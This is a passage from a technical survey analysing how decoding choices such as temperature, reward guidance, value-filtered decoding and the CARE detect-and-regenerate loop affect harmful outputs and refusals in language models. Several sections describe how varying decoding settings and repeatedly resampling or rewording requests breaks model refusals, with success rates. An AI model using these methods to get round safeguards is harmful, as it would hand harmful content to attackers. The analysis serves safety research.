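In the earlier four-token example, the insult was the least likely option. Now suppose it is the most likely, with a probability of 0.50, and the three harmless adjectives have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The reward model gives the insult a score of 0.1 and the adjectives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the insult's probability from 50% to 68%. At T = 0.25 it reaches 88%, and greedy decoding chooses the insult every time. Reward guidance at β = 5 multiplies the original probabilities by e^0.5, e^4.5, e^4 and e^3.5. The products are about 0.82, 27.0, 8.19 and 1.66, which sum to 37.7, so the insult's probability falls to 0.82/37.7, or about 2.2%.

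Guidance now changes the output much more, though. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.63 nats, compared with 0.10 when the insult was unlikely. Most of this change is unavoidable, because any method that reduces the insult from 50% to 2.2% has a KL divergence of at least 0.59 nats. Eliminating a harmful option with probability h requires a KL divergence of at least −ln(1 − h), which is 0.05 nats for h = 0.05 and 0.69 for h = 0.50. The same method will therefore look more disruptive when tested on prompts where harm is likely than on prompts where it is rare.

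A short calculation shows which tokens gain from a lower temperature. Write s for 1/T. The adjusted probability of token x satisfies

ln q(x) = s · ln p(x) − ln Σ p(y)^s,

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Its rate of change as s rises is

ln p(x) − Σ q(y) · ln p(y).

As the temperature falls, a token gains probability while its original log-probability is above the average under the current distribution. At T = 1, that average is minus the entropy. The entropy in the example is 1.14 nats, so the threshold probability is e^−1.14, or 0.32. The token at 0.50 therefore gains probability, and the other three lose it.

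The threshold for gaining probability rises as the temperature falls, until only the most likely token gains. A harmful token that is almost as likely as the top one can therefore become more common at first and then less common. Suppose the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and the token at 0.40 is harmful. Its probability rises to 43% at T = 0.5, then falls to 38% at T = 0.25, 24% at T = 0.1 and zero under greedy decoding. An experiment that tests only two temperatures can easily miss this rise and fall.

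Raising the temperature helps little when the insult is the most likely token. At T = 2, the insult's probability falls only from 50% to 38%, and with four options it can never fall below 25%. In a real vocabulary, much of the probability it loses would go to thousands of implausible tokens.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

So far the calculation has covered a single step. It is tempting to assume that temperature does the same thing to whole responses, making each likely response more likely in proportion to some power of its probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove that it is false. Let α = 1/T, and consider all the responses that continue with token x. Ordinary temperature sampling gives x a weight proportional to

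(Σ p(response))^α,

whereas sharpening the distribution over whole responses gives it a weight proportional to

Σ p(response)^α.

Temperature sums the probabilities of all responses that continue from a token and then raises the sum to a power, so it makes no difference whether the sum comes from one likely response or a thousand unlikely ones. Whole-response sharpening raises each response's probability to the power before summing, which favors tokens that lead to a few very likely responses.

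*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and responses two tokens long. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b*, both tokens are equally likely. The four responses *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* therefore have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares and rescales the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, so responses starting with *b* get a total probability of 0.308. If the probabilities of the four complete responses are squared and rescaled instead, responses starting with *b* get only 0.213.

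The difference between lowering the temperature and sharpening whole responses could matter for safety because refusals tend to follow a formula. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of 91 refusals by the small model Qwen2.5 7B began with the same few words. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.4, always in the same words, and complies with probability 0.6, in ten equally likely wordings. If the first token decides between refusing and complying, T = 0.5 squares the weight of each option, which reduces the chance of refusal to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. Sharpening whole responses by the same power squares the probability of each wording instead, which raises the chance of refusal to 0.16/(0.16 + 10 × 0.0036), or 82%.

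Lowering the temperature would favor the harmful response if it had a fixed wording, such as a memorized passage of abuse, while the safe responses varied. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step to find a complete one with high probability, offers some evidence of this danger. Xu and colleagues found that it made GPT-2 Large and CTRL markedly more toxic after toxic openings, especially when it kept more partial responses.

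Sharpening whole responses also takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du repeatedly pick a random position, regenerate the text from there and accept or reject the new version according to its probability. With enough repetitions, the results follow the intended distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such samplers fail to reproduce that distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation. Karan and Du were trying to improve reasoning, and their benchmarks include no test of harm, so the effect on refusals has been calculated but not measured.

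### Refusals by instruction-tuned models

Developers train most chatbots to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Lowering the temperature of these models should make their most likely response more dependable, so the effect on harm depends mainly on whether that response is a refusal or compliance.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times at each temperature: 0 (greedy decoding), 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all receive the same label.

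Part of this variation arose at a fixed temperature. On average, the five responses to a prompt did not all get the same label for 7.8% of prompts at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. Greedy decoding should give identical responses, but small rounding differences in parallel computation can change which token has the highest probability. At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text five times on 73% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 18%.

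Some of the instability came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. It labeled identical text inconsistently for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 gave the same response every time. The measured instability also depended on the label categories. Across all 20 responses, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. Many of the unstable prompts asked for copyrighted text, which is less serious than instructions for violence, and none of the prompts about self-harm met his threshold for instability.

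Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because they give the most stable behavior. His data support the stability claim, but stable behavior can be harmful. The rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to help anyone. Randomness may also have turned some likely compliance into refusal or partial compliance, as one would expect from the four-token example.

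A larger experiment also found that temperature affects consistency more than average harm. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and at three levels of numerical precision. They had six models judge about 322,000 responses. Instability reached 53% at T = 1 among the more vulnerable models, even where the average rate of harmful compliance changed only modestly. Storing the parameters with fewer bits usually had little effect on safety and did not systematically amplify the effect of temperature. The 53% is a maximum, and such rates depend on how many responses the researchers compare, so the figure does not show that these models were twice as unstable as Larsen's.

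Other studies disagree about the average effect of temperature. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that models based on Llama were always more harmful at T = 0.7 than at T = 0, but found no discernible effect in models based on Mistral. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that harmful responses from its safety-trained models generally became more common as the temperature rose, with a sharp increase above 0.8 on one benchmark. *Q-resafe* (2025) shows a single example of the opposite, which chance could explain, in which Llama 2 7B Chat gave a safe answer at T = 0.9 and an unsafe one at T = 0.7.

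Howard and colleagues studied prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding. They tested seven models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, using truncation to keep the text coherent. At T = 2.0, the models still refused these prompts 91.9% of the time on average. But when each model answered each prompt ten times, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At T = 1.0, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%.

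These figures exaggerate the value of low temperatures as a general safety measure. The greedy response to each of these prompts was a refusal, so sampling could only reduce the number of refusals. On prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the responses at T = 2.0 were harmful. Sampling might reduce harm on prompts whose greedy answer is harmful, but neither set of results covers those prompts. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so answering them would be an improvement.

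The researchers' method starts each response with greedy decoding. If the opening matches a known form of refusal, the system completes and returns it. Otherwise, the system discards the opening and samples a fresh response at the chosen temperature. The method raised the average refusal rate at T = 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts the model does not refuse. It avoids much of the loss of variety that comes from lowering the temperature for every prompt, but it offers no extra protection when the greedy response complies with a harmful request.

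### One answer and several tries

An average harm rate can stay the same while the risk to someone facing a persistent attacker changes a great deal. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, always complies with 20 of them and always refuses the other 80. Its average harm rate is 20%, and asking ten times does not change the number of requests that succeed. Now suppose it complies with every request one time in five. The average is still 20%, but ten tries produce at least one harmful answer for 89% of the requests. In general, if a request has a probability p of getting a harmful answer and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one in K tries is

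1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed a change of this sort in Llama 2 Chat. They gave the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions 100 malicious requests and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings. The average harm rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose with temperature. The probability of compliance fell for many requests. For others it increased from almost zero to slightly above zero, which made at least one harmful response in 49 tries more likely.

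In a well-known comparison, Huang and colleagues reported that varying the decoding settings broke the safeguards of Llama 2 13B Chat on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt. These figures are not directly comparable because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the 89% came from selecting the best of 392 responses and the 31% from a single response. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

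In another test, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from a published study, 50 times each at T = 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that their judge counted as harmful. This figure overstates the danger because some of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on dating apps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. By the author's informal count, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. With a detector that counted any answer without refusal phrases as harmful, the figure was 100%.

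Larsen's data suggest that repeated asking works on a minority of requests, but often within a few tries. Of 3,504 prompt-model pairs, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. For those pairs, he estimates a median of two tries to get a compliant answer.

Lowering the temperature helps against repeated attempts when the most likely response is a refusal, because identical requests then get nearly identical answers. An attacker can still reword the request between tries, which makes the answers vary again even under greedy decoding.

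### Effects on bias and variety

Temperature also changes how a model writes about groups of people. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo continue prompts such as "The man worked as" at temperatures between 0.4 and 0.9, and used a classifier to find continuations that portrayed the group negatively. As the temperature rose, the share of negative continuations by GPT-2 increased from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. Lowering the temperature therefore reduced negative text about both groups but widened the gap between them from about 5 percentage points to 11. Whether this made the model fairer depends on whether fairness means less negative text or more equal treatment.

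Even the direction of a measured bias can depend on temperature. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, generated ten-token continuations with GPT-2 and found them more toxic for men than for women at T = 0.6 but not at T = 1. They also drew 20 continuations per prompt and compared groups by the most toxic ones. Toxicity was 32% higher for Hispanic and Latino Americans than for European Americans when they counted only the most toxic continuation, but 5% higher when they counted the ten most toxic.

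Dhamala and colleagues found that more varied text was also more often negative, with correlations above 0.83 for every decoding method they tried. So reducing harm by lowering the temperature usually means giving up variety. For example, if a response has ten steps, each with the four options from the original example, two responses will be identical about 0.004% of the time at T = 1, 0.2% at T = 0.5 and 9% at T = 0.25.

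The loss of variety at low temperatures may not matter for a factual question, but it does for fiction. Very low temperatures also encourage the repetitive loops typical of greedy decoding. *Writer-R1* (2026) tested a writing model with four billion parameters and got better scores at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 than at lower ones. Methods that generate several responses and select the best also need the responses to differ, which is one reason to tune temperature and reward weight together.

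### Where users can still set the temperature

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its temperature, but several leading commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.2, no longer allow this. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page states that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. LiteLLM, a service that connects software to many models, lists an error in its documentation for any other value with Fable 5.1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting. According to OpenRouter, Anthropic had already dropped the setting from Claude Opus 4.7.

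OpenAI restricted the temperature setting with GPT-5. The model accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user posted in the *GPT-5 models* thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Some later versions, including GPT-5.4, accept other values only when the user turns reasoning off.

Users of these models can no longer lower the temperature to reduce harm, and attackers cannot raise it to weaken refusals. The restriction also makes outside testing harder, because evaluators cannot request a greedy answer and must draw more samples to learn what a model usually does. Larsen found that with Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict of five on 98.7% of prompts under greedy decoding, but on 90.3% at T = 1.

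## Value-filtered decoding compared with three reward-guided methods

RAD and lowering the temperature both change the probabilities at every step, even in responses that would have been harmless anyway. Changing such a response is a false intervention, which makes the text no safer and may make it worse. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) propose a method that limits false interventions and compare it with three older ones. They ran each of the four methods at five settings, which gives a trade-off curve for each method.

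All four methods use the value function, V, which is the probability that a partly written response will end up safe if the base model finishes it. Measuring V directly would take many completions at every step, so the researchers trained a small neural network to estimate it from the base model's internal state. They trained the network on 16 or 24 sampled responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B labeled these responses as safe or unsafe and later judged the results.

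### How the four methods choose a token

Controlled decoding gives each token x a probability proportional to p(x) · exp(λV(x)), where V is the reward and λ is the strength setting. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied this exponential formula for reward guidance to single tokens. In the comparison, the decoder draws 40 candidate tokens from the base model, reweights them by exp(λV) and samples one. Since V lies between 0 and 1, the reweighting can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^λ, which is about 1.2 at λ = 0.2 and 22,000 at λ = 10.

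*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), short for "alignment as reward-guided search", instead adds w times the reward to the model's own score for each of the most likely tokens. In the comparison, the total is p(x) + w · V(x), and the decoder always picks the token with the highest total, so at w = 0 ARGS is greedy decoding.

CARDS, introduced in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses rejection sampling to screen out low-scoring candidates. Its threshold moves steadily toward a target r*, the strength setting, as the response gets longer. CARDS always accepts a candidate that meets the threshold and sometimes accepts one that falls short. With the tolerance used in the comparison, a candidate 0.05 below the threshold has a 61% chance of being accepted, and one 0.2 below has a 14% chance.

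Value-filtered decoding has a fixed threshold, c, and no tolerance. The decoder draws one token from the base model and keeps it if V is at least c. Otherwise, it draws 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it keeps the one with the highest V. Apart from this fallback, the decoder samples from the base model's distribution with the failing tokens removed and the other probabilities rescaled. Einbinder and colleagues prove that no other distribution that excludes those tokens is closer to the base model in KL divergence.

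The earlier example with a likely insult shows how the rules differ. Using its reward scores as values gives the insult a value of 0.1 and the three harmless adjectives values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Method and setting | Insult | First adjective | Second adjective | Third adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Controlled decoding, λ = 0.2 | 46% | 33% | 16% | 5% |
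| Controlled decoding, λ = 2 | 18% | 54% | 22% | 6% |
| Controlled decoding, λ = 10 | 0.05% | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| ARGS, w = 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ARGS, w = 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CARDS, threshold 0.5 | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Value filter, c = 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The filter removes the insult and keeps the adjectives in their original 6:3:1 ratio. Controlled decoding at λ = 10 suppresses the insult almost as well, but it also shifts probability among the adjectives because of small differences in value that may not matter. ARGS always picks the insult until w reaches 0.25, then always picks the first adjective. CARDS comes very close to the filter. Li and colleagues note that CARDS becomes a hard cutoff as its tolerance shrinks to zero, so the filter is roughly CARDS with no tolerance and a constant threshold. Much of the filter's novelty is in how the threshold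 is set and what can be proved about it.

### The bound on false interventions

Suppose for now that V is known exactly. The filter alters a response if V drops below c at any point in it. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe responses in which this happens is at most

c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p],

where p is the base model's probability of answering the prompt safely and E is the average over safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the second factor is 1/9. Setting c = 0.1 makes the first factor 1/9 as well, so the filter alters at most 1/81, or about 1.2%, of safe responses. Setting c = 0.5 makes the first factor 1, and the limit rises to about 11%.

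A simple count gives the same numbers. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. When V first falls below 0.1 in a response, the chance of a safe ending is less than one in ten, so the group of responses where this happens includes, on average, fewer than one safe response for every nine unsafe ones. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, the group can include at most about 11 safe ones, or 1.2% of the 900.

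The published proof follows a single response as the model writes it. It defines

S = (1 − V)/V · p/(1 − p),

which starts at 1, because V equals p before the first token. By Bayes' rule, S is the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. It measures how strongly the text suggests an unsafe ending.

Among safe responses, S is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. For example, suppose p is 0.9 and the first token is *a* with probability 0.8 or *b* with probability 0.2. After *a*, V is 0.975 and S is 0.23. After *b*, V is 0.6 and S is 6. Safe responses begin with *a* 86.7% of the time and with *b* 13.3% of the time, so the average of S among them is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, the same as its starting value.

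Under Ville's inequality, a 1939 result, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, V falls below c exactly when S exceeds 9 × 9 = 81, which gives the bound of 1/81. The bound covers the whole response, so it does not get worse as responses get longer.

The average in the formula also simplifies to the overall share of unsafe responses divided by the overall share of safe ones, because prompts with a high p supply more of the safe responses and so get more weight. The bound therefore depends only on c and on how often the base model gives safe responses. In the experiments, base models did so 84%, 76% and 86% of the time on the three datasets, so with exact values and c = 0.5 the limits would be 19%, 32% and 16%.

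Exact values would also make complete safety possible. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never makes responses less safe on average and that the chance of a safe ending stays at or above c. Their definitions imply a stronger result. V before a token is the average of V after it, so at least one next token always has a value at least as high as the current one, and the filter never runs out of permitted tokens if p is at least c. V for a complete response is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so any complete response that passes the filter must be safe, even if c is tiny. With exact values, a developer could therefore choose a very small c and get only safe responses with almost no false interventions. The trade-off between safety and false interventions exists in practice because V has to be estimated.

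InferenceGuard has a similar gap between theory and practice, but its guarantee concerns safety instead of false interventions. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response a safety budget. A cost model adds to a running total as harmful content is generated, and the decoder heavily penalizes any continuation that uses up the budget. They prove that an optimal decoder stays within budget with probability one, provided that some decoder can do so at finite cost. The practical version searches a limited number of continuations and may miss the optimum. It stayed within budget on 91.04% of test prompts with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and on 100% with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. A response counts as safe if the cost model's total is at most 10, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the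 cost model measures harm.

### Why the threshold needs calibration

The proof of the false-intervention bound fails once an estimate replaces V, because the estimate need not be a martingale. An estimator that returned 0.05 for every text would cause the filter to interfere with every safe response at c = 0.1. The real estimator is much better than that, but its probabilities still differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the position in the response. This may be partly because training gave unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones. That weighting alone would turn a true probability of 0.9 into an estimate of about 0.79.

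Einbinder and colleagues restore control by calibrating c on responses that were not used to train the estimator. They take 1,000 responses from the base model, keep the safe ones and record the lowest estimated value in each. The filter would have altered a response only if this minimum was below c. They choose the highest c that would have altered no more than a target share, α, of the safe responses, after a small correction for the limited sample size. With 860 safe responses and α = 5%, up to 42 of the minimums may fall below c.

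As a result, the filter alters at most a share α of safe responses on average. This guarantee holds for any estimator, because a poor one only leads to a lower c and less improvement in safety. In the experiments, the measured rate of false interventions closely followed α. However, the guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble those used for calibration, which may not be true if a system's users change or someone attacks it. It is also an average, so the filter could alter safe responses to one kind of harmless question much more often than to others.

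### The experiment and its results

The base models were Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets for training and testing the safety of chatbots. Each point on the trade-off curves is an average over 500 prompts.

| Method | Strength setting | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Value filter | Target rate of false interventions, α | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 |
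| Controlled decoding | Weight on value, λ | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 10 |
| CARDS | Target value, r* | 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 |
| ARGS | Weight on value, w | 0.001, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |

The researchers measured safety, helpfulness, an overall quality score from a separate reward model, and similarity to the base model's response to the same prompt. To measure similarity, they converted each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 for identical texts.

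Value-filtered decoding scored clearly higher on similarity than the other methods. It also had the best trade-offs between safety and similarity and between quality score and similarity. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable to those of the other methods and sometimes better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. All four methods ran at similar speeds.

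The next table shows how the filter's effects grow with α on HH-RLHF. The safety and helpfulness figures come from a smaller test of about 200 prompts, judging by its standard errors.

| α | Responses left unchanged | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

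Large gains in safety required changing most responses. At α = 0.65, the share of safe responses was 12 percentage points higher than the base model's 84%, but the filter altered 69% of all responses. Raising α to 0.85 changed many more responses with no measured gain in safety. At that setting, the filter also used its fallback in 68% of cases on this dataset, compared with less than 10% at lower settings. Einbinder and colleagues advise against using it.

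At α = 0.05, the filter altered about 17% of responses but did not measurably improve safety. If it altered 5% of the safe responses, as intended, those account for about 4 of the 17 percentage points. The other 13 points must come from the unsafe responses, which made up only 16% of the total. So the filter apparently detected most of the unsafe responses but usually replaced them with text that was still unsafe. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a small improvement could have gone undetected, but probably not one of 13 points. A low threshold c lets the model continue a risky response as long as the estimated chance of a safe ending stays above c.

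Some interventions made a safe response unsafe. In one published example, a user asks whether the model knows how to make Molotov cocktails. The base model declines and suggests legal alternatives, while the filtered version starts to describe a Molotov cocktail. With exact values, filtering could not have led to an unsafe response.

The judge's instructions define helpfulness as doing what the user asked, so refusing to help with a crime counts as unhelpful. Some of the drop in helpfulness from 50% to 43% may therefore reflect refusals that a developer would want. The score still allows a comparison between methods at equal safety, but it does not measure how much worse the answers to harmless questions became.

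### What the similarity score rewards

The filter leads on similarity partly because it is designed to leave most responses unchanged, and an unchanged response has a similarity of exactly 1. High similarity is useful to a developer who has already tested the base model's style and accuracy and wants to preserve them. But similarity is not valuable in itself, and the methods differ much less in helpfulness, so users would probably notice less of an improvement than the similarity curves suggest.

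The score may also depend on how each method uses random numbers. If a model samples its tokens, two runs on the same prompt will usually produce different texts even without any intervention. The filter can leave 83% of responses identical to the base model's only if both runs use the same random draws. Einbinder and colleagues report that the other three methods changed every response.

This is plausible for ARGS, because greedy decoding seldom reproduces a sampled response, but it is surprising for CARDS. At r* = 0.05, the CARDS threshold for a prompt with a value of 0.85 starts at 0.29 and falls to 0.05. CARDS immediately accepts any token that meets the threshold, so with the same random draws it should have left most responses unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the methods used random numbers differently, so CARDS and controlled decoding produced fresh samples even where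 they hardly intervened.

Comparing two independent responses from the base model could measure this effect, but the paper does not report such a control. If their average similarity were 0.8, a number chosen for illustration, controlled decoding at λ = 0 would score 0.8 even though it does not alter the base model's sampling. The filter at α = 0.05 would score about 0.97, even if its altered responses were no closer to the originals than a fresh sample. KL divergence would avoid the problem because it compares probabilities instead of individual texts. Mudgal and colleagues used it to compare methods when they introduced controlled decoding.

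Fresh sampling could also distort a second result. Einbinder and colleagues split the HH-RLHF results by whether the output was safe, apparently meaning the base model's original response. They found that the three older methods reduced safety, similarity and helpfulness on the safe group, and attribute this to frequent intervention. But resampling alone would cause some of this drop. If every prompt had an 84% chance of a safe answer, a second sample from the base model would be unsafe for 16% of the prompts whose first answer was safe. The actual share is probably smaller, because some prompts almost always get safe answers and others seldom do.

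The filter probably does have a large advantage in similarity over controlled decoding when the exponential reweighting is strong, and a much smaller one at the weakest setting. Suppose every candidate at every step is harmless and their values differ by no more than 0.02. The filter does nothing as long as the values are above c, but controlled decoding still shifts a little probability toward the higher values. Even with the random draws matched as closely as possible, it might have to change up to 0.1% of tokens at λ = 0.2 and up to 5% at λ = 10. Over 100 tokens, that could alter up to about 10% of responses at the weaker setting and more than 99% at the stronger one.

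### The test of robustness to errors

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that the filter is less sensitive to errors in the estimated values, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. To test this, they added random noise to the estimates at every step. The noise level is a multiple of the estimate's normal variation over a response. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

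| Dataset and method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, value filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, value filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, controlled decoding | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails, value filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
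| BeaverTails, controlled decoding | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons. But it was already safer without noise, by 3 percentage points on HH-RLHF, 14 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 4 on BeaverTails. Robustness depends on how much performance falls when noise is added, and the filter was no more robust than controlled decoding. Between no noise and the strongest noise, the filter's safety rate rose by 1 point on HH-RLHF but fell by 6 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3 on BeaverTails. Controlled decoding's rate fell by 1.5 points on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails and did not change on PKU-SafeRLHF. The standard errors are about 2 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance. The clearest change in the table is the filter's drop of 8.5 points on PKU-SafeRLHF at a noise level of 1.

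The choice of settings explains much of the initial gap. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of its five settings, on all three datasets. The filter ran at α = 0.45 on HH-RLHF, 0.65 on BeaverTails and 0.85 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The gap was widest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where α was at the level the researchers advise against. They chose these settings so that both methods would have a similar minimum value, but the filter applies that minimum to every token, while controlled decoding applies it only to the average. Matching the methods on helpfulness, or on safety measured without noise, would have made the effect of noise easier to see.

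Controlled decoding is also less sensitive to noise at a weak setting, because it makes little use of the estimates. The researchers prove that errors of up to η can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability at one step. For errors of up to 0.2, this limit is 2% at λ = 0.2 and 76% at λ = 10. The filter's limit depends on the combined probability of tokens with values close to the threshold c. If every token should pass, but tokens with a combined probability of 30% are within 0.2 of the threshold, errors of this size can shift 30% of the probability. In theory, the filter should therefore often be more robust than strong controlled decoding, but the experiment compared it with weak controlled decoding.

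Noise could also push acceptable tokens below the threshold, causing false interventions. If this happens at 2% of steps, 87% of 100-token responses will contain at least one. Recalibrating c with the noise present would reduce false interventions, but the lower threshold would also let more harmful text through. Safety rates do not show false interventions, and the table reports neither their frequency nor helpfulness.

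### How the older methods were adapted

All four methods use the same value estimates, so differences in the results come from the decoding rules and not from the quality of separate reward models. Sharing the estimates may also have helped the older methods. CARDS and ARGS originally scored unfinished text with reward models trained on complete responses. Li and colleagues found that such scores remain accurate when the text stops at the end of a meaningful segment. But *TreeBoN* (2024), a paper on a competing search method, reports little correlation between the scores of partial and full responses for texts longer than 128 tokens, even with meaningful segments.

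The adaptation also removed a central feature of CARDS. The original method accepts or rejects whole segments, which end when the model becomes uncertain about the next token or after a limit such as 32 tokens. Einbinder and colleagues apply the rule to one token at a time. Another reimplementation, in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), kept the segments. Rejecting a segment lets the model replace a whole risky phrase, whereas rejecting a single token may only change how the same idea is worded. However, the original method improved safety only modestly, reducing the rate at which harmful AdvBench requests succeeded against Mistral 7B from 71% to 63%.

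Mudgal and colleagues tested two versions of controlled decoding. One reweights single tokens, and the other samples several blocks of tokens and keeps the block with the highest value. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the single-token version improved little on the baselines, but the block version improved on them substantially. Larger blocks, up to the 32 tokens they tested, generally gave better trade-offs. The comparison with value-filtered decoding includes only the single-token version, so it supports a conclusion only about rules for choosing one token at a time. The block version of controlled decoding or the original CARDS might do better.

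The comparison also lacks a baseline with a lower temperature. The only unguided method listed is ordinary sampling, which gave safe responses to 76% to 86% of prompts. Because these models are usually safe, a lower temperature might have reduced harm without a value estimator or calibration data.

The ARGS curve starts at w = 0.001, where the method is almost the same as greedy decoding because the value can change the choice only if the top candidates' probabilities differ by less than 0.001. The other three curves start near ordinary sampling, so some of the difference between ARGS and the other methods comes from removing randomness, and some from the value function. Khanov and colleagues described a version of ARGS that samples from its candidates, which would have been easier to compare. In their test, it had a slightly lower average reward than the greedy version (6.56 compared with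 6.87) but a higher diversity score (0.77 compared with 0.67).

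## Detecting harm, going back and regenerating: the CARE experiments

Value-filtered decoding estimates the risk at every token. A coarser approach lets the base model write freely until a separate detector finds harmful text, then deletes the last stretch and rewrites it under guidance. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with several kinds of guidance. It compared applying two of them to every token of every response with applying them only to the rewritten stretches, so the results show how much a method's performance depends on where it intervenes.

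### How the loop works

CARE keeps the newest b tokens of a response in a buffer hidden from the user. After every b/2 new tokens, a guard model classifies the text as safe or unsafe, based on the question and the whole response so far. If the text is safe, generation continues and older tokens move from the buffer to the user's screen. If it is unsafe, the system empties the buffer, returns the model to its state b tokens earlier and generates b new tokens with an intervention switched on. The guard then checks the new text. This repeats until the text passes or the system has made N attempts. Generation then continues in either case, so harmful text can still get through.

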